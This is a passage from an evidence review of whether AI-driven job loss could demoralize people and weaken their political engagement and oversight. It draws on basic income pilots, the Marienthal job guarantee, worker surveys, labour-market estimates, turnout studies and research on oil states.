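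Larger payments had less effect in the United States. From late 2020, the research organization OpenResearch paid 1,000 people on low incomes in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month for three years, and paid a comparison group of 2,000 people $50 a month. Recipients felt less stressed in the first year, but the improvement had faded by the second. They worked a little over an hour less per week, and their leisure time increased more than their time on any other activity. Broockman and colleagues (2024) found little effect on recipients' political participation. The American recipients had no employment office supervising them, so the money could not free them from supervision as it had freed the Finns.

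In a German pilot, just over a hundred people living alone received €1,200 a month for three years. *Welfare for the 21st century* (2026), an Economics for Inclusive Prosperity brief by Maximilian Kasy and Lukas Lehner, summarizes the results that Kasy and his co-authors published in 2025. Mental health, life satisfaction and sense of purpose improved greatly, and a substantial part of the gains lasted after the payments stopped. The researchers link these gains to a stronger feeling of autonomy. Recipients also saved more, gave more away, slept more and spent more time with friends. The payments had practically no effect on whether people worked.

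Kasy and Lehner suggest that the German payments worked better than those in several North American trials because they were more generous and predictable. That can't be the whole explanation, since OpenResearch paid a similar amount for just as long. The American recipients were poorer, and many had children, so they may have needed the money for bills the Germans did not have.

Most of the German recipients had jobs and kept them, so the pilot is good evidence that extra money helps people who work, but it provides little evidence about people who have only the money. A permanent income for everyone would differ from all these trials in other ways. A nurse who knows the payments will stop in three years has good reason to keep her job. If she did stay at home, most of her friends would still be at work during the day, and her neighbours would still think adults ought to have jobs. She also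 has nothing to gain by forming a pressure group with the other recipients, because the trial will end on schedule whatever they do.

Alaska has paid nearly all its residents a permanent yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. Economics for Inclusive Prosperity notes that researchers have found little harm to employment. But the dividend is usually only one or two thousand dollars, so hardly anyone could stop working because of it.

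### A guaranteed job in Marienthal

In October 2020, Austria's employment service began guaranteeing a job to every resident of Gramatneusiedl who had been unemployed for at least nine months. The municipality includes Marienthal, where Jahoda and her colleagues had studied unemployment ninety years earlier. After about eight weeks of training, participants got either a subsidized job with an ordinary employer or a place in a new social enterprise. They were paid at least the minimum wage for their occupation. They renovated furniture, looked after public gardens and helped elderly residents, and some proposed their own projects.

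Kasy and Lehner (2025), in *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal*, evaluated the programme. They sorted the first 62 participants into 31 pairs of similar age, sex, education, health and work history, then chose at random which member of each pair would start first. The early group began work in December 2020 and the late group in April 2021. In February 2021, between the two dates, Kasy and Lehner surveyed both groups. These were the differences on a scale from 0 to 1:

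| What a job provides | Advantage of the early group | Could it be chance? |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom from financial strain | 0.20 | Unlikely |
| Social recognition | 0.14 | Unlikely |
| Activity | 0.11 | Possibly |
| Social contact | 0.09 | Quite possibly |
| Collective purpose | 0.06 | Quite possibly |
| Time structure | 0.05 | Quite possibly |

The early group was clearly better off on all six together, and its members also reported higher well-being. They showed no clear improvement in physical health, anxiety, depression or trust, and they rated their social status no higher than the late group did. Kasy and Lehner conclude that the programme had large effects on time structure, purpose and status, but the randomized comparison does not support this for any of the three separately. Only 43 people answered these questions, so the comparison could easily have missed real effects.

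For a second comparison, Kasy and Lehner surveyed long-term unemployed people in three similar towns that had no job guarantee. The late group, still in training, rated its status higher than people in those towns did, at 0.61 compared with 0.50. A year later, when both the early and late groups had started work, participants' ratings were still 0.13 higher than those in the other towns. The promise of a job may have raised people's status before they had done any work, which would explain why the early and late groups did not differ. But only about a third of the people contacted in the other towns answered, compared with about three quarters in Gramatneusiedl, so those who answered may not have been typical.

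The jobs also raised average monthly income from €888 to €1,280, and the trial had no group that received the extra money without a job. In *Employing the Unemployed of Marienthal* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, Kasy and Lehner acknowledge this but think the extra income is unlikely to explain such large effects. But it could explain a good part of them, since financial strain improved the most. Their 2026 brief recommends a basic income for the general population and guaranteed jobs for the long-term unemployed. That seems sensible, but no trial has randomly assigned long-term unemployed people to receive either a job or the same amount in cash.

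How people responded to a job offer is more telling than how they felt. The participants had been unemployed for an average of about four and a half of the previous ten years. They had to attend the training to keep their benefits, but they could refuse the job without penalty, and nobody who was offered one refused. If long unemployment had taught them that effort was useless, at least some should have refused, so they seem to have been demoralized rather than helpless.

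The guarantee nearly eliminated long-term unemployment in the municipality and did not noticeably raise short-term unemployment. The guarantee might do less for people's self-respect if AI could do the same work better. A carpenter who restores furniture for the local museum can believe that the town needs him. He might find that harder if everyone knew that a machine could finish the job in an hour and that the town was employing him for his own good. Kasy and Lehner did not measure voting or group membership, so it is unknown whether participants who regained recognition also became more active citizens.

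### What workers say they would do

Most people with jobs say they would give them up for a secure income. In his 2026 survey, Jacobs asked workers what share of their salary they would need as a guaranteed income to quit. Slightly more than half would accept 80 percent, and about three quarters would accept 100 percent. But a fifth would stay even for 120 percent, the highest amount in the survey. That share was about the same among people on low and high incomes. It was highest, at 29 percent, in India, where the online sample consisted mostly of educated office workers.

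Jacobs divided workers into four groups according to what they valued most about their jobs. He also asked what they would do if they were made redundant and received a basic income, and let them choose several activities:

| What they value most | Share of workers | Would refuse 120% of salary | Would volunteer or care for others | Would look for paid work or start a business |
|---|---|---|---|---|
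| Purpose, learning or contribution | 33% | 23% | 57% | 46% |
| Pay and benefits | 26% | 14% | 46% | 39% |
| Company and belonging | 23% | 17% | 51% | 46% |
| Status and recognition | 17% | 17% | 45% | 55% |

Among those who worked mainly for the pay, 79 percent would also spend time on leisure such as rest, hobbies or travel. People who valued status were willing to quit for the least money, typically 70 percent of their salary. Jacobs suggests that some of them would use the income to look for a more prestigious job or start a business. If AI had taken those jobs too, this group might be the most disappointed of the four.

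Jacobs concludes that a basic income may be necessary but might not make up for what people lose besides pay. The workers' answers support this conclusion for a minority of them, but his method probably exaggerates how many people care most about something other than money. About a third of the workers he classified gave their top rating to more than one kind of benefit, and he assigned them to whichever was least common among workers as a whole. Someone who gave both pay and purpose the top rating was therefore counted as working for purpose.

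The differences between the groups are also modest. Even among people who work for the pay, nearly half say they would volunteer or look after others. If they did, a society without jobs could have more civic activity than today's, though caring for a grandchild or a sick parent, however valuable, does not help anyone keep watch on a government. People also may not do what they say they would. OpenResearch's recipients used their extra time mainly for leisure, much as Americans had done when they lost working hours in the Great Recession. And someone who would gladly quit her job in exchange for money might still resent being laid off.

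The four groups were about equally likely to support right-wing or populist parties, so the political answers don't show that people who work for more than money are especially drawn to populism. People who expected AI to replace them were also no more likely than others to support these parties. In Britain, where Jacobs asked additional questions, people who worked mainly for the pay were further left on economic policy and more willing to dismantle political institutions than those who worked for a sense of purpose.

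People who expected to lose their jobs to AI were, if anything, less pessimistic about its effect on politics. About half of those who valued purpose, companionship or status and expected AI to replace them also thought it would be good for jobs in their industry, which makes this less surprising. They may have expected to move to a better job, in which case their answers are a poor guide to how they would react if there were no jobs to move to. People who expected to lose their jobs were also willing to quit for less money than people who felt secure. Workers who think they will soon lose their jobs may settle for a smaller income than they could have won while employers still needed them.

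## What has AI done to morale and political engagement so far?

By December 2026, AI had not clearly put enough people out of work to show whether people who lose their jobs to it withdraw from politics. Most of the evidence concerns people who only expect AI to take jobs. They seem less willing to take part in decisions about AI after reading that it will replace workers. But workers and residents have organized against AI and automation, with some success.

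### How many jobs are missing?

The United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict, according to a November 2026 estimate by RAISE US and the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that AI's effects may be showing up as slower hiring rather than rising unemployment. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. RAISE US and the Burning Glass Institute attribute the gap mainly to people firms never hired, and treat AI as only a possible cause.

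The size of the gap depends heavily on which trend the researchers extend. Levanon, the institute's chief economist, assumed in *Three Million Missing Jobs* that white-collar employment would have kept growing by 1.9 percent a year, as it did from 2015 to 2019, and got a figure twice as large. The actual fall in employment is modest. In February 2026, Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) put it at 1.9 percent since November 2022, in industries whose output had kept growing.

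OpenAI released ChatGPT that same month, so AI can hardly have started the decline. The Burning Glass Institute's *Rough time for office workers* (2026) also attributes it to firms overhiring during the pandemic and then correcting for it. A study by Cline and Kaymak, reported by ThePrint, found that unemployed American graduates aged 22 to 27 have been finding jobs more slowly since about 2000.

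Other estimates suggest that AI has done little damage to employment overall. SmarterArticles' *Mass AI Job Losses Have Not Arrived* (2026) summarizes two of them. *The Economist* estimated in September 2026 that AI had created about a million American jobs since mid-2023, though some of these may have other causes, compared with 200,000 layoffs that employers attributed to AI. In a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, more than 90 percent said AI had not changed employment at their firm in the previous three years. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a paper from the investment firm Apollo, found no detectable effect on employment in the occupations that use AI most, but slower growth in real wages.

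Workers blame AI for far more job losses than employers do. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) describes a survey of 1,250 American workers that the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon commissioned in the summer of 2026. About 3 percent said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, and about 9 percent said AI had helped them to a promotion or other advancement. Three percent of the American workforce would be around five million people, or 25 times the layoffs in *The Economist*'s estimate. Only about 40 respondents reported losing a job to AI, so the figure is rough, but sampling error can't explain a gap of that size. Either employers understate AI's role or workers blame it for losses that had other causes. The second possibility matters for withdrawal because people react to what they believe caused their job loss.

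### Why never being hired may be different

The 1.5 million missing jobs do not mean that 1.5 million people are out of work. A graduate who would have become a financial analyst may be working in a hospital or selling houses. She has lost the career she expected but still has a wage, a routine and colleagues, so findings about unemployed people probably overstate the harm to her.

A graduate who can't find a job may be harder to mobilize than someone who has been laid off. Claims staff dismissed by an insurer know one another, know the date it happened, and can picket the building. But if the insurer stops recruiting, the people it would have hired never meet. They have no union, and in the United States they usually can't claim unemployment insurance because they have no recent earnings. None of them can be sure that AI was the reason. They are also at the age when unemployment seems to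 reduce later voting most.

People whom firms would have hired if not for AI are harder to study than people who were laid off. Researchers can follow everyone who worked at a factory that closed, but there is no list of people whom a firm would have hired. The best approach is probably to compare graduates in exposed subjects, such as accounting, with people who took the same degree a few years earlier and with graduates in less exposed subjects.

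Some people have left an occupation before losing their jobs in it. SmarterArticles retells newspaper interviews with a software engineer who joined the police because AI had taken much of the fun out of coding, and a Canadian graphic designer who started a personal-training business. In attribution theory, theirs was a specific attribution, because they stopped believing in one kind of work and put their effort into another. These are individual stories, and newspapers are more likely to interview people who started again than people who withdrew.

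### Telling people that AI will replace workers

The closest test of AI's effect on political engagement is *Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement* (Granulo, Raff and Fuchs, 2026). The study examined how believing that AI replaces workers affects people's view of democracy, whether or not the belief is true.

Granulo and colleagues began with a survey of 37,079 people in 38 European countries. People who thought AI destroys more jobs than it creates were less satisfied with democracy and less politically engaged with technology, even after the researchers accounted for their politics, social background and attitudes to technology. Tognetti (2026), in *AI job fears linked to lower trust in democracy*, dates the survey to April and May 2021, a year and a half before ChatGPT, so respondents were not reacting to anything like today's AI. They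 were also only slightly pessimistic on average, scoring 3.16 on a scale from 1 to 5 with a midpoint of 3, although ScienceBlog's *Why Fears About Job Loss Could Destroy Democracy* calls this score "well above the neutral midpoint".

A survey like this can't show which came first, so Granulo and colleagues also ran two experiments with nationally representative samples, one with 1,202 people in Britain and one with 1,200 in the United States. Participants read about a future in which AI either eliminates more jobs than it creates or creates more than it eliminates. Those who read about net job losses reported greater erosion of trust in democracy and were less willing to engage politically with future AI developments.

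ScienceBlog describes the effect as "very large" but doesn't give a number or say which of the two outcomes it means. The effect is unlikely to be due to chance, because Granulo and colleagues reported the same pattern among 400 Americans in an earlier preprint, and it appeared again in the larger samples.

The experiments provide less clear evidence about withdrawal. Nobody read a neutral text, so the difference between the groups could mean that bad news discouraged people, that good news encouraged them, or both. If the good news caused most of the difference, fear of AI might not be reducing engagement at all. Participants also answered just after reading a single text, so the experiments don't show whether the effect lasts long enough to change later behavior, such as voting.

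The study also measures engagement narrowly. A call-centre worker who reads that AI will eliminate jobs may not want to join a discussion about the future of AI, but may still vote for whoever promises to protect call centres, and perhaps join a union. By the study's measure, she would be less engaged, even though she had become more active in ways that could matter more.

The experiments also do not show that demoralization was the cause. The University of Vienna, where Raff and Fuchs work, says in its account that the study did not examine the exact psychological mechanisms. Participants may have felt hopeless, or they may have concluded that a government that lets AI take people's jobs will not listen to them, which is closer to lost leverage than to demoralization. Granulo suggests telling people that democratic choices can still shape how AI affects work. That sounds sensible, but the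 experiments did not test it, because they varied only what people read about jobs.

In the 2016 experiment by Aytaç and colleagues, unemployed Americans became more willing to vote after reading a text that held politicians responsible for unemployment. The text about AI, according to the published summaries, predicted job losses without naming anyone responsible, and it made people less willing to engage than the hopeful alternative did. The two experiments differ too much for a firm conclusion, but the results fit the idea that misfortune discourages people when nobody seems responsible for it. Researchers could easily test this with a version of the AI text that blames a particular company or minister.

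In March 2024, Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang told some randomly chosen Americans that job-threatening AI would arrive soon and others that it was further off. According to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*, those who heard it was imminent were not significantly more alarmed than the others, and they did not demand new policies. This is compatible with the results of Granulo and colleagues, because Menon and Zhang varied when the threat would come rather than whether AI destroys jobs. But it suggests that urgent forecasts may not bring people into politics.

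People who expect harm from AI do have political demands. *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI* reports a survey in which 37.5 percent of respondents thought AI would replace workers' skills, reduce employment and wages, and benefit only firms. This group favoured taxing and regulating AI and wanted less immigration. Another 33.5 percent thought AI would complement workers' skills, and the rest were sceptical or unsure. These answers don't contradict the experiments, because people can want a tax on AI and still think there is no point in asking for one. They do suggest that some voters would listen to a party with a plan for AI.

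### Harm before anyone loses a job

AI could also demoralize people who stay employed. Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, built a model of how this might happen. Gans (2026), in *Replaceable but Employed*, assumes that workers care about two things besides pay, which are producing something useful and making a difference by doing it themselves. In simplified form, the meaning a worker gets from a task is

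*M* = *a* × *V* + *b* × (*V* − *F*)

where *V* is the value of what she produces and *F* is the value she thinks would exist if she had not done the work. The numbers *a* and *b* are how much she cares about each part.

A translator might produce a leaflet for hospital patients that is worth 10. Without her, the hospital would have used a clumsy translation worth 4, so her contribution is 6. Then a company demonstrates an AI system that could produce a leaflet worth 9. Her leaflet is still worth 10, but her contribution falls to 1. This happens even if the hospital doesn't buy the system, as long as she believes it works. If the AI leaflet would be worth 11, her contribution falls to −1, and she is aware as she works that patients would be better off without her.

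If her wages adjust fully, the hospital has to pay her more to do a job that has become less rewarding, and a machine that was too expensive before may now be worth buying. If her wages do not adjust, she bears some of the loss. An outside developer can profit either way. Gans shows that a public demonstration lowers the value of the human alternative, which helps create demand for the machine. Gans calls this a "meaning externality", a loss that falls on people who have no say in the sale. In the model, this externality can also make meaningful work a better target for automation than dull work, because employers used to get it for lower wages.

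The model is theoretical, and its assumptions are open to question. Many translators presumably already knew that another translator could have done the job, and took pride in it anyway. SmarterArticles' *AI Takes the Meaning First* (2026) notes that Gans also counts meaning as a benefit even when it rests on a false belief that an honest demonstration would correct.

The same article cites a European study by Nikolova, Cnossen and Nikolaev. Between 2005 and 2020, the use of industrial robots rose by an average of 389 percent, which was associated with a 3.5 percent loss of meaningfulness for the average worker. This loss is small relative to the increase in robots, but robots threaten fewer kinds of work than AI does.

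If employers were compensating people for less meaningful work, wages should have risen faster in occupations that use AI heavily than in others. Edlich and Slok instead found a 6.7 percent decline in real wage growth in these occupations after 2023. This doesn't refute Gans, because lower demand for workers could have outweighed any compensation, but it suggests that workers have not been paid for any loss of meaning in their work.

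Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, raise the separate concern that AI may especially affect the tasks that make workers happy or give them a sense of agency. They had 202 American workers rate 171 computer tasks they knew well, with questions about whether each task felt worthwhile, how happy it made them and how much freedom it gave them. They then used the language model GPT-4o to simulate workers' ratings of 10,131 tasks across 512 occupations, and used patents to estimate which tasks AI could perform or greatly speed up. These tasks scored higher on creativity, happiness and freedom than the tasks AI was less likely to affect, which depended more on relationships, meeting people and noticing their emotions.

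The language model's ratings matched people's ratings fairly well, and most of the results also appeared in the human ratings alone. But when Ranjit and colleagues used only the human ratings, they no longer found that exposed tasks required more novel ideas. Their most striking claim, about creativity, therefore depends on the model's estimates of what workers feel.

More importantly, they measured how people feel about tasks today, not whether AI had demoralized anyone. A designer whose software now drafts ten layouts in a minute may feel she has lost the best part of her job, or she may enjoy choosing among them. AI might also leave people with more of the work that involves others, which is what many would miss most if they lost their jobs.

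AI's effect on morale seems to depend on how people use it. beSpacific's *Passive AI use at work increases feelings of work meaninglessness* reproduces the abstract of a 2026 study by Lee and colleagues, who ran an experiment with 269 people and a survey of 270. Relying on AI lowered people's confidence in their ability, their sense that the work was theirs, and the meaning they found in it. Working with the AI more actively reduced these effects. Lower confidence resembles the subjective incompetence that psychiatrists see in demoralized patients, but feeling less capable after letting a machine do a task is much milder than hopelessness.

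Being monitored by AI may have a similar effect. In *Let Me Check on You* (Nikolova, 2026), 2,172 Dutch adults judged descriptions of workplaces that differed only in who monitored safety. They expected work to be less satisfying and less meaningful when AI did some or all of the monitoring than when human supervisors did it.

Fear of replacement can also make people work harder. SmarterArticles describes a November 2026 study that surveyed technology employees twice. Those who thought AI might displace them were more prone to burnout, through what the study calls "defensive workaholism", and the effect was strongest among people who found their work most meaningful. Jacobs found that, among similar people, those who feared for jobs in their own industry were more distrustful of politics. An engineer who works until ten every night to look indispensable has little time for a tenants' association,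 even if she has not become helpless.

### Signs of mobilization

Data centres have probably drawn more people into local politics than job losses have. By early 2025, Data Center Watch, which tracks disputes over data centres, had counted 142 activist groups in 24 American states and $64 billion worth of projects that opponents had helped block or delay. Residents mostly complain about electricity bills, water, noise and farmland. In November 2025, voters in Georgia elected two Democrats to the commission that regulates the state's electricity prices, after a campaign in which rising bills and data centres were major issues.

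These campaigns show that people can still slow the growth of AI when a county board or state commission can refuse a proposal. They provide much less evidence about displaced workers. A copywriter whose clients have gradually left lacks the concrete grievance, the neighbours who share it and the public hearing that a farmer has when he fights a data centre next to his land.

Unions have won limits on technology where employers still needed their members. Hollywood writers struck for 148 days in 2023, and their contract prevents studios from requiring them to use AI. Dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts struck for three days in October 2024 and later secured limits on port automation. Both groups acted before machines could do their work, which counts against the idea that people would give up too early.

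The evidence so far suggests that AI has had less effect on national elections than on local disputes. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) wrote in March that AI had not become a strongly polarizing issue in advanced democracies, and they surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy to investigate why. In the American midterm campaign, Leading the Future, a political fund backed by technology investors, raised more than $100 million to oppose strict state regulation of AI, and Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that wants stronger safeguards. But company spending can make AI an election issue even if no displaced workers take part.

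*The Electoral Consequences of AI Adoption* (Antoniades, Balcazar and colleagues, 2025), the main study of how AI has affected actual votes, found that AI adoption helped the party in power. The study compared American counties in the 2020 and 2024 presidential elections, measuring AI hiring as the share of local demand for workers that came from job advertisements mentioning AI. To reduce the selection effect, it predicted AI hiring from each county's existing occupations and the sudden arrival of ChatGPT. Where AI hiring was one standard deviation higher, the Democrats, who held the presidency, gained 3.4 percentage points. The gain was about five points in Republican-leaning areas and two in Democratic strongholds.

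Antoniades and colleagues give two reasons. Moderate voters rewarded the government for a good local economy, and the new jobs attracted educated people, who tend to vote Democratic. But one standard deviation in AI hiring was only about 0.1 percent of vacancies, and so few jobs seem unlikely to have changed so many votes by themselves. AI hiring may partly reflect which counties were thriving for other reasons, although the result held up in checks for import competition, robots and the pandemic.

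The study covers places where AI brought work, so it can't show what voters do where AI takes work away. It also measures vote shares rather than turnout, so a county could swing towards the Democrats while its unemployed residents stayed at home, and the results wouldn't show that they hadn't voted.

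## How could withdrawal weaken control over governments, firms and AI?

People who withdraw from public life lose some influence directly, because politicians have less reason to please them. They may also stop helping to monitor governments, firms and AI systems. Researchers have studied the direct loss more closely, by looking at what happens when many people start or stop voting.

### When turnout changes, does policy?

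*Voting Rules, Turnout, and Economic Policies* (Cantoni, Pons and Schäfer, 2024) describes two ways turnout can affect policy. If poor people stop voting, the candidates who win will tend to have less in common with them. Politicians in office will also favour the groups they expect to vote next time. The best evidence comes from reforms that brought in large numbers of new voters. The Voting Rights Act of 1965 abolished obstacles such as literacy tests, which had kept Black people in the American South from registering. Black communities then received a larger share of public spending. In Brazil, voting machines that displayed candidates' photographs helped less educated people cast valid ballots, and spending on public health rose. But Cantoni and colleagues found hardly any good causal studies of smaller changes in turnout.

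Compulsory voting is a closer parallel to withdrawal, because it affects people who have the vote but don't use it. *Does Compulsory Voting Increase Support for Leftist Policy?* (Bechtel, Hangartner and Schmid, 2016) examines the Swiss canton of Vaud, where police collected fines from nonvoters at their homes between 1925 and 1948. The law raised turnout in national referendums by almost 30 percentage points and support for left-wing positions by up to 20. Many of these referendums were about pensions, taxes and job security, so poorer people stood to lose a lot by not voting.

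By contrast, *Compulsory Voting, Turnout, and Government Spending* (Hoffman, León and Lombardi, 2017) found that weakly enforced fines for not voting in Austria raised turnout by about 10 percentage points but changed neither state spending nor election results. The additional voters tended to have little interest in politics and no party loyalty.

Klien, Melki and Pickering, in *Voter Turnout and Intergenerational Redistribution*, studied Austrian municipalities after 1992, when a court decision ended compulsory voting in four of the nine states. Older people kept voting, while many younger people stopped. Education's share of the budget fell by 29 percent in the municipalities with the most elderly residents and rose by 19 percent in those with the fewest. The rise apparently occurred because well-off young people, who want good schools, also kept voting. The two effects roughly cancelled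 out in a municipality with an average number of elderly people, which may be why Hoffman and colleagues found no effect at the state level.

Flanders stopped requiring people to vote in local elections in 2024, and turnout fell by almost 26 points. In the rest of Belgium, where voting remained compulsory, it fell by only about three points, according to PsyPost. But *Abolishing Compulsory Voting* (Hooghe and Stiers, 2025) found that less educated people were not significantly more likely than others to stop voting, and that the average policy preferences of the electorate hardly changed.

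Who stops voting therefore seems to matter at least as much as how many do. If displaced office workers stop voting while shareholders in AI companies continue, parties have less reason to propose taxing AI profits. If people of all kinds lose interest equally, policy may stay much the same. The change in Vaud was also at least ten times as large as the fall in turnout that researchers usually find among people who lose their jobs. Lower turnout among the displaced would probably shift policy only if there were very many of them or they wanted very different things from everyone else.

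### Unions, newspapers and auditors

Voters can punish a government only for things they know about, and they often depend on organizations to find out. Suppose scheduling software at a warehouse starts shortening workers' breaks by a few minutes. A union representative who hears the same complaint from forty packers can demand the records. If the packers have all left the union, each may assume the clock is wrong.

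Unions also mobilize voters whom other campaigns miss. Bechtel and colleagues cite experiments in which ordinary get-out-the-vote campaigns mostly mobilized people who were already likely to vote, widening the gap between voters and nonvoters. They expect unions to narrow this gap because supporters of the right are generally more likely to vote anyway. The decline in membership after job loss is therefore more worrying than the small decline in voting, though none of this directly shows that governments or firms behave worse when associations shrink.

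American local papers lost nearly half their circulation in two decades, according to *When the Local Newspaper Leaves Town* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2021). In *When the local newspaper leaves town*, Heese, Pérez-Cavazos and Peter (2022) found that after a local paper closed, violations at large companies' nearby facilities rose by 1.1 percent and penalties by 15.2 percent, which suggests that the violations also became more serious. These figures cover only the violations that regulators caught, so the true increase could be larger.

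The evidence about public officials is less clear. Columbia Journalism Review reports that prosecutors became more likely to settle corruption cases with a plea deal after a newspaper closed. But the same analysis found no meaningful link between the rate of corruption cases and the amount of reporting, as measured by freedom-of-information requests and articles mentioning officials. A closure may also cost taxpayers money by raising the interest rate on public borrowing. Nieman Reports quotes an estimate that a rise of a tenth of a percentage point adds $650,000 to the cost of an average bond issue.

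Most of these newspapers closed because they lost advertising and readers to the internet, not because reporters lost hope. The studies still show what can happen when a watchdog disappears for any reason. Withdrawal could have the same result if readers cancel their subscriptions, as many people in Marienthal did, or if graduates stop seeing journalism, law, auditing or the civil service as worthwhile careers. But employers could also shrink these professions by giving junior work to AI, even if many graduates applied.

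Fewer people could still provide as much oversight as before. One auditor with a good AI system might check every invoice a ministry pays, where a whole team used to check one in fifty. But she still has to know when to distrust the system, and she may have learned that by checking invoices herself as a trainee.

### Skills that nobody practises

Yao (2026) argues in *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* that even if an AI system never makes a mistake, people could lose the ability to explain, challenge or repair its work. The paper calls this "capacity dissolution", and it can happen even as the work continues and perhaps improves. In one example, a public agency sends an applicant a clear and formally correct decision, but nobody the applicant can reach can explain why the rule takes the form it does.

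This differs from enfeeblement, or ordinary loss of skill. Someone can forget how to do long division without losing any control over her life. Specialists can also keep their skills while capacity dissolves around them. Yao lists five abilities that people need if they are to stay in charge of work they have delegated:

- setting the goals
- giving reasons for the results
- contesting them
- refusing or revising the arrangement
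- taking part in the shared practice through which people learn all this

An AI system could carry out a city's traffic plan perfectly, but that would not show whether the city should put drivers or pedestrians first.

Yao does not expect everyone to become an expert, but ordinary people need somewhere to take complaints, and lawyers, officials and reporters need enough independent judgment to act on them. A few remaining experts can't replace these intermediaries, because most people would have no way to reach the experts. A formal right of appeal also helps little if nobody has learned how to use it.

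The loss builds up because people miss a chance to practice each time they successfully delegate a task. A law student who expects AI to do legal research may let it write her essays. Her university still receives good essays, so it may not notice that she can't defend an argument. A law firm that hires her may not notice either, as long as its AI system drafts good contracts. The problem appears when a client wants to challenge a decision made by another AI system, and by then the firm may have nobody who has ever contested one.

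Yao's argument is conceptual and doesn't measure how much capacity anyone has lost. It also applies to cheerful students, so capacity dissolution is not evidence of demoralization. Demoralization could make the loss of capacity worse, since someone who expects to be useless has little reason to learn anything difficult. But Yao accepts that AI can also make expertise more widely available and act as a patient tutor. A claimant who can't afford a lawyer might understand her rights better with AI than without it.

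### Does it matter if most people stop paying attention?

Democracies have survived for generations even though a small minority does most of the oversight and many voters know little about what their government is doing. Cantoni and colleagues even describe models in which elections produce better results if poorly informed people abstain.

But the power of auditors, judges and reporters depends partly on everyone else. An audit report can't remove a minister, but she worries about it because it might make the front page and anger a million people. In 1984 the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz compared this kind of oversight to a fire alarm, because legislators respond to complaints from citizens and interest groups instead of patrolling every government office. Such oversight can work even if nobody is thinking about the government from day to day, provided that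 people would complain when something went wrong and legislators would respond.

The important question is whether people could still be mobilized, and turnout in a quiet year is weak evidence of that. Some evidence suggests they could be. Cantoni and colleagues describe an experiment in which the political scientist Victoria Shineman paid people to vote in a city election, and they also learned more about what was on the ballot. Unemployed Americans responded to a text that blamed politicians, and Marienthal's long-term unemployed accepted guaranteed jobs. However, the Austrians who voted only because they had to were still poorly informed, and Klien and colleagues link the end of compulsory voting to a fall in political interest, perhaps because interest fades when people have fewer occasions to act on it.

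Public inattention would therefore weaken control only if the people who raise the alarm also disappeared, or if the public stopped responding to them. After years without a public response, officials might also come to believe that nobody will respond. They could be wrong, and a scandal might then bring down the government. But an official who no longer fears a scandal could sign a twenty-year contract for an AI system before anyone finds out what it does.

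### Lost leverage and the oil states

Citizens could also lose control of their government without withdrawing, if it no longer needed them. The closest thing to a test of this is the rentier state, which is funded by income from resources such as oil. Its rulers can keep taxes low and hand out jobs and favours, so they need their citizens' consent less.

Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, expect taxes on AI to affect governments much as oil income does. They weaken the comparison by claiming that most people in oil states such as Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is not true of Saudi and Omani citizens. Many of these citizens live comfortably but can't vote their rulers out, so the two countries are a better example of what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment than of mass poverty.

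Researchers disagree about whether oil keeps rulers in power. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, objected that oil countries may differ from others in lasting ways that have nothing to do with oil. They followed countries over time, using data going back to 1800, and found no sign that resource wealth prevented democracy.

Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and found that the answer depends on the period. No country produced much oil before 1918, and until the 1970s a handful of foreign companies kept most of the profits. Governments then seized the companies' assets or forced them to accept worse terms. Between 1940 and 1980, oil producers became democracies at almost the same rate as other countries. After 1980, other countries did so at more than twice the oil producers' rate.

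This timing fits the leverage theory, because oil began to matter politically when governments began to receive the money from it. It also suggests a problem with taxing AI companies to fund a basic income. The basic income would replace people's wages, but the tax revenue might also make the government less dependent on those people.

Oil seems to do less harm where people have already built strong institutions. Ross's (2015) review found robust evidence that petroleum helps authoritarian governments survive, but this does not show that it destroys democracies. Bergougui and Murshed (2020) studied 100 developing countries and found apparent evidence of a resource curse when they did not account for existing democratic institutions. Masi et al. (2024) found that income from some resources weakens a state's ability to raise taxes, but not where other institutions constrain the executive. Guyana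 recently discovered huge oil reserves, but Swenson and Schmoll argue that oil has not transformed its politics as the theory predicts. Much of the older research also relied on poor data about the sources of government revenue, according to *Taxation, Non-Tax Revenue and Democracy*.

A democracy funded by AI profits might therefore keep its freedoms for a long time. Courts, parliaments and audit offices help protect those freedoms, but they need people to staff and defend them, so widespread withdrawal could remove that protection. Oil states still need human soldiers, police and officials. A government that used AI for those jobs would depend even less on its citizens, so the evidence from oil states could understate the danger.

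Rulers whose money comes from oil can still fear their citizens. In early 2011, as uprisings spread through the Arab world, the Saudi king promised around $130 billion in new spending on areas such as housing, jobs and benefits. Saudis had protested very little by then, so he was apparently responding to the possibility that they would.

### Taking advice from AI

People can also lose influence while taking part, if the opinions they express are not really their own. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, and the other two co-wrote the 2025 paper by Kulveit and colleagues.

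The study counts people as disempowered in a situation if they have false beliefs about it, make value judgments that don't reflect their own values, or act against those values. For example, a woman who wants to save a local forest but is short of time might ask AI to write her comment to the planning authority. If the comment misstates her position, she has taken part in the decision without expressing her view, but she would still appear in participation statistics as an active citizen.

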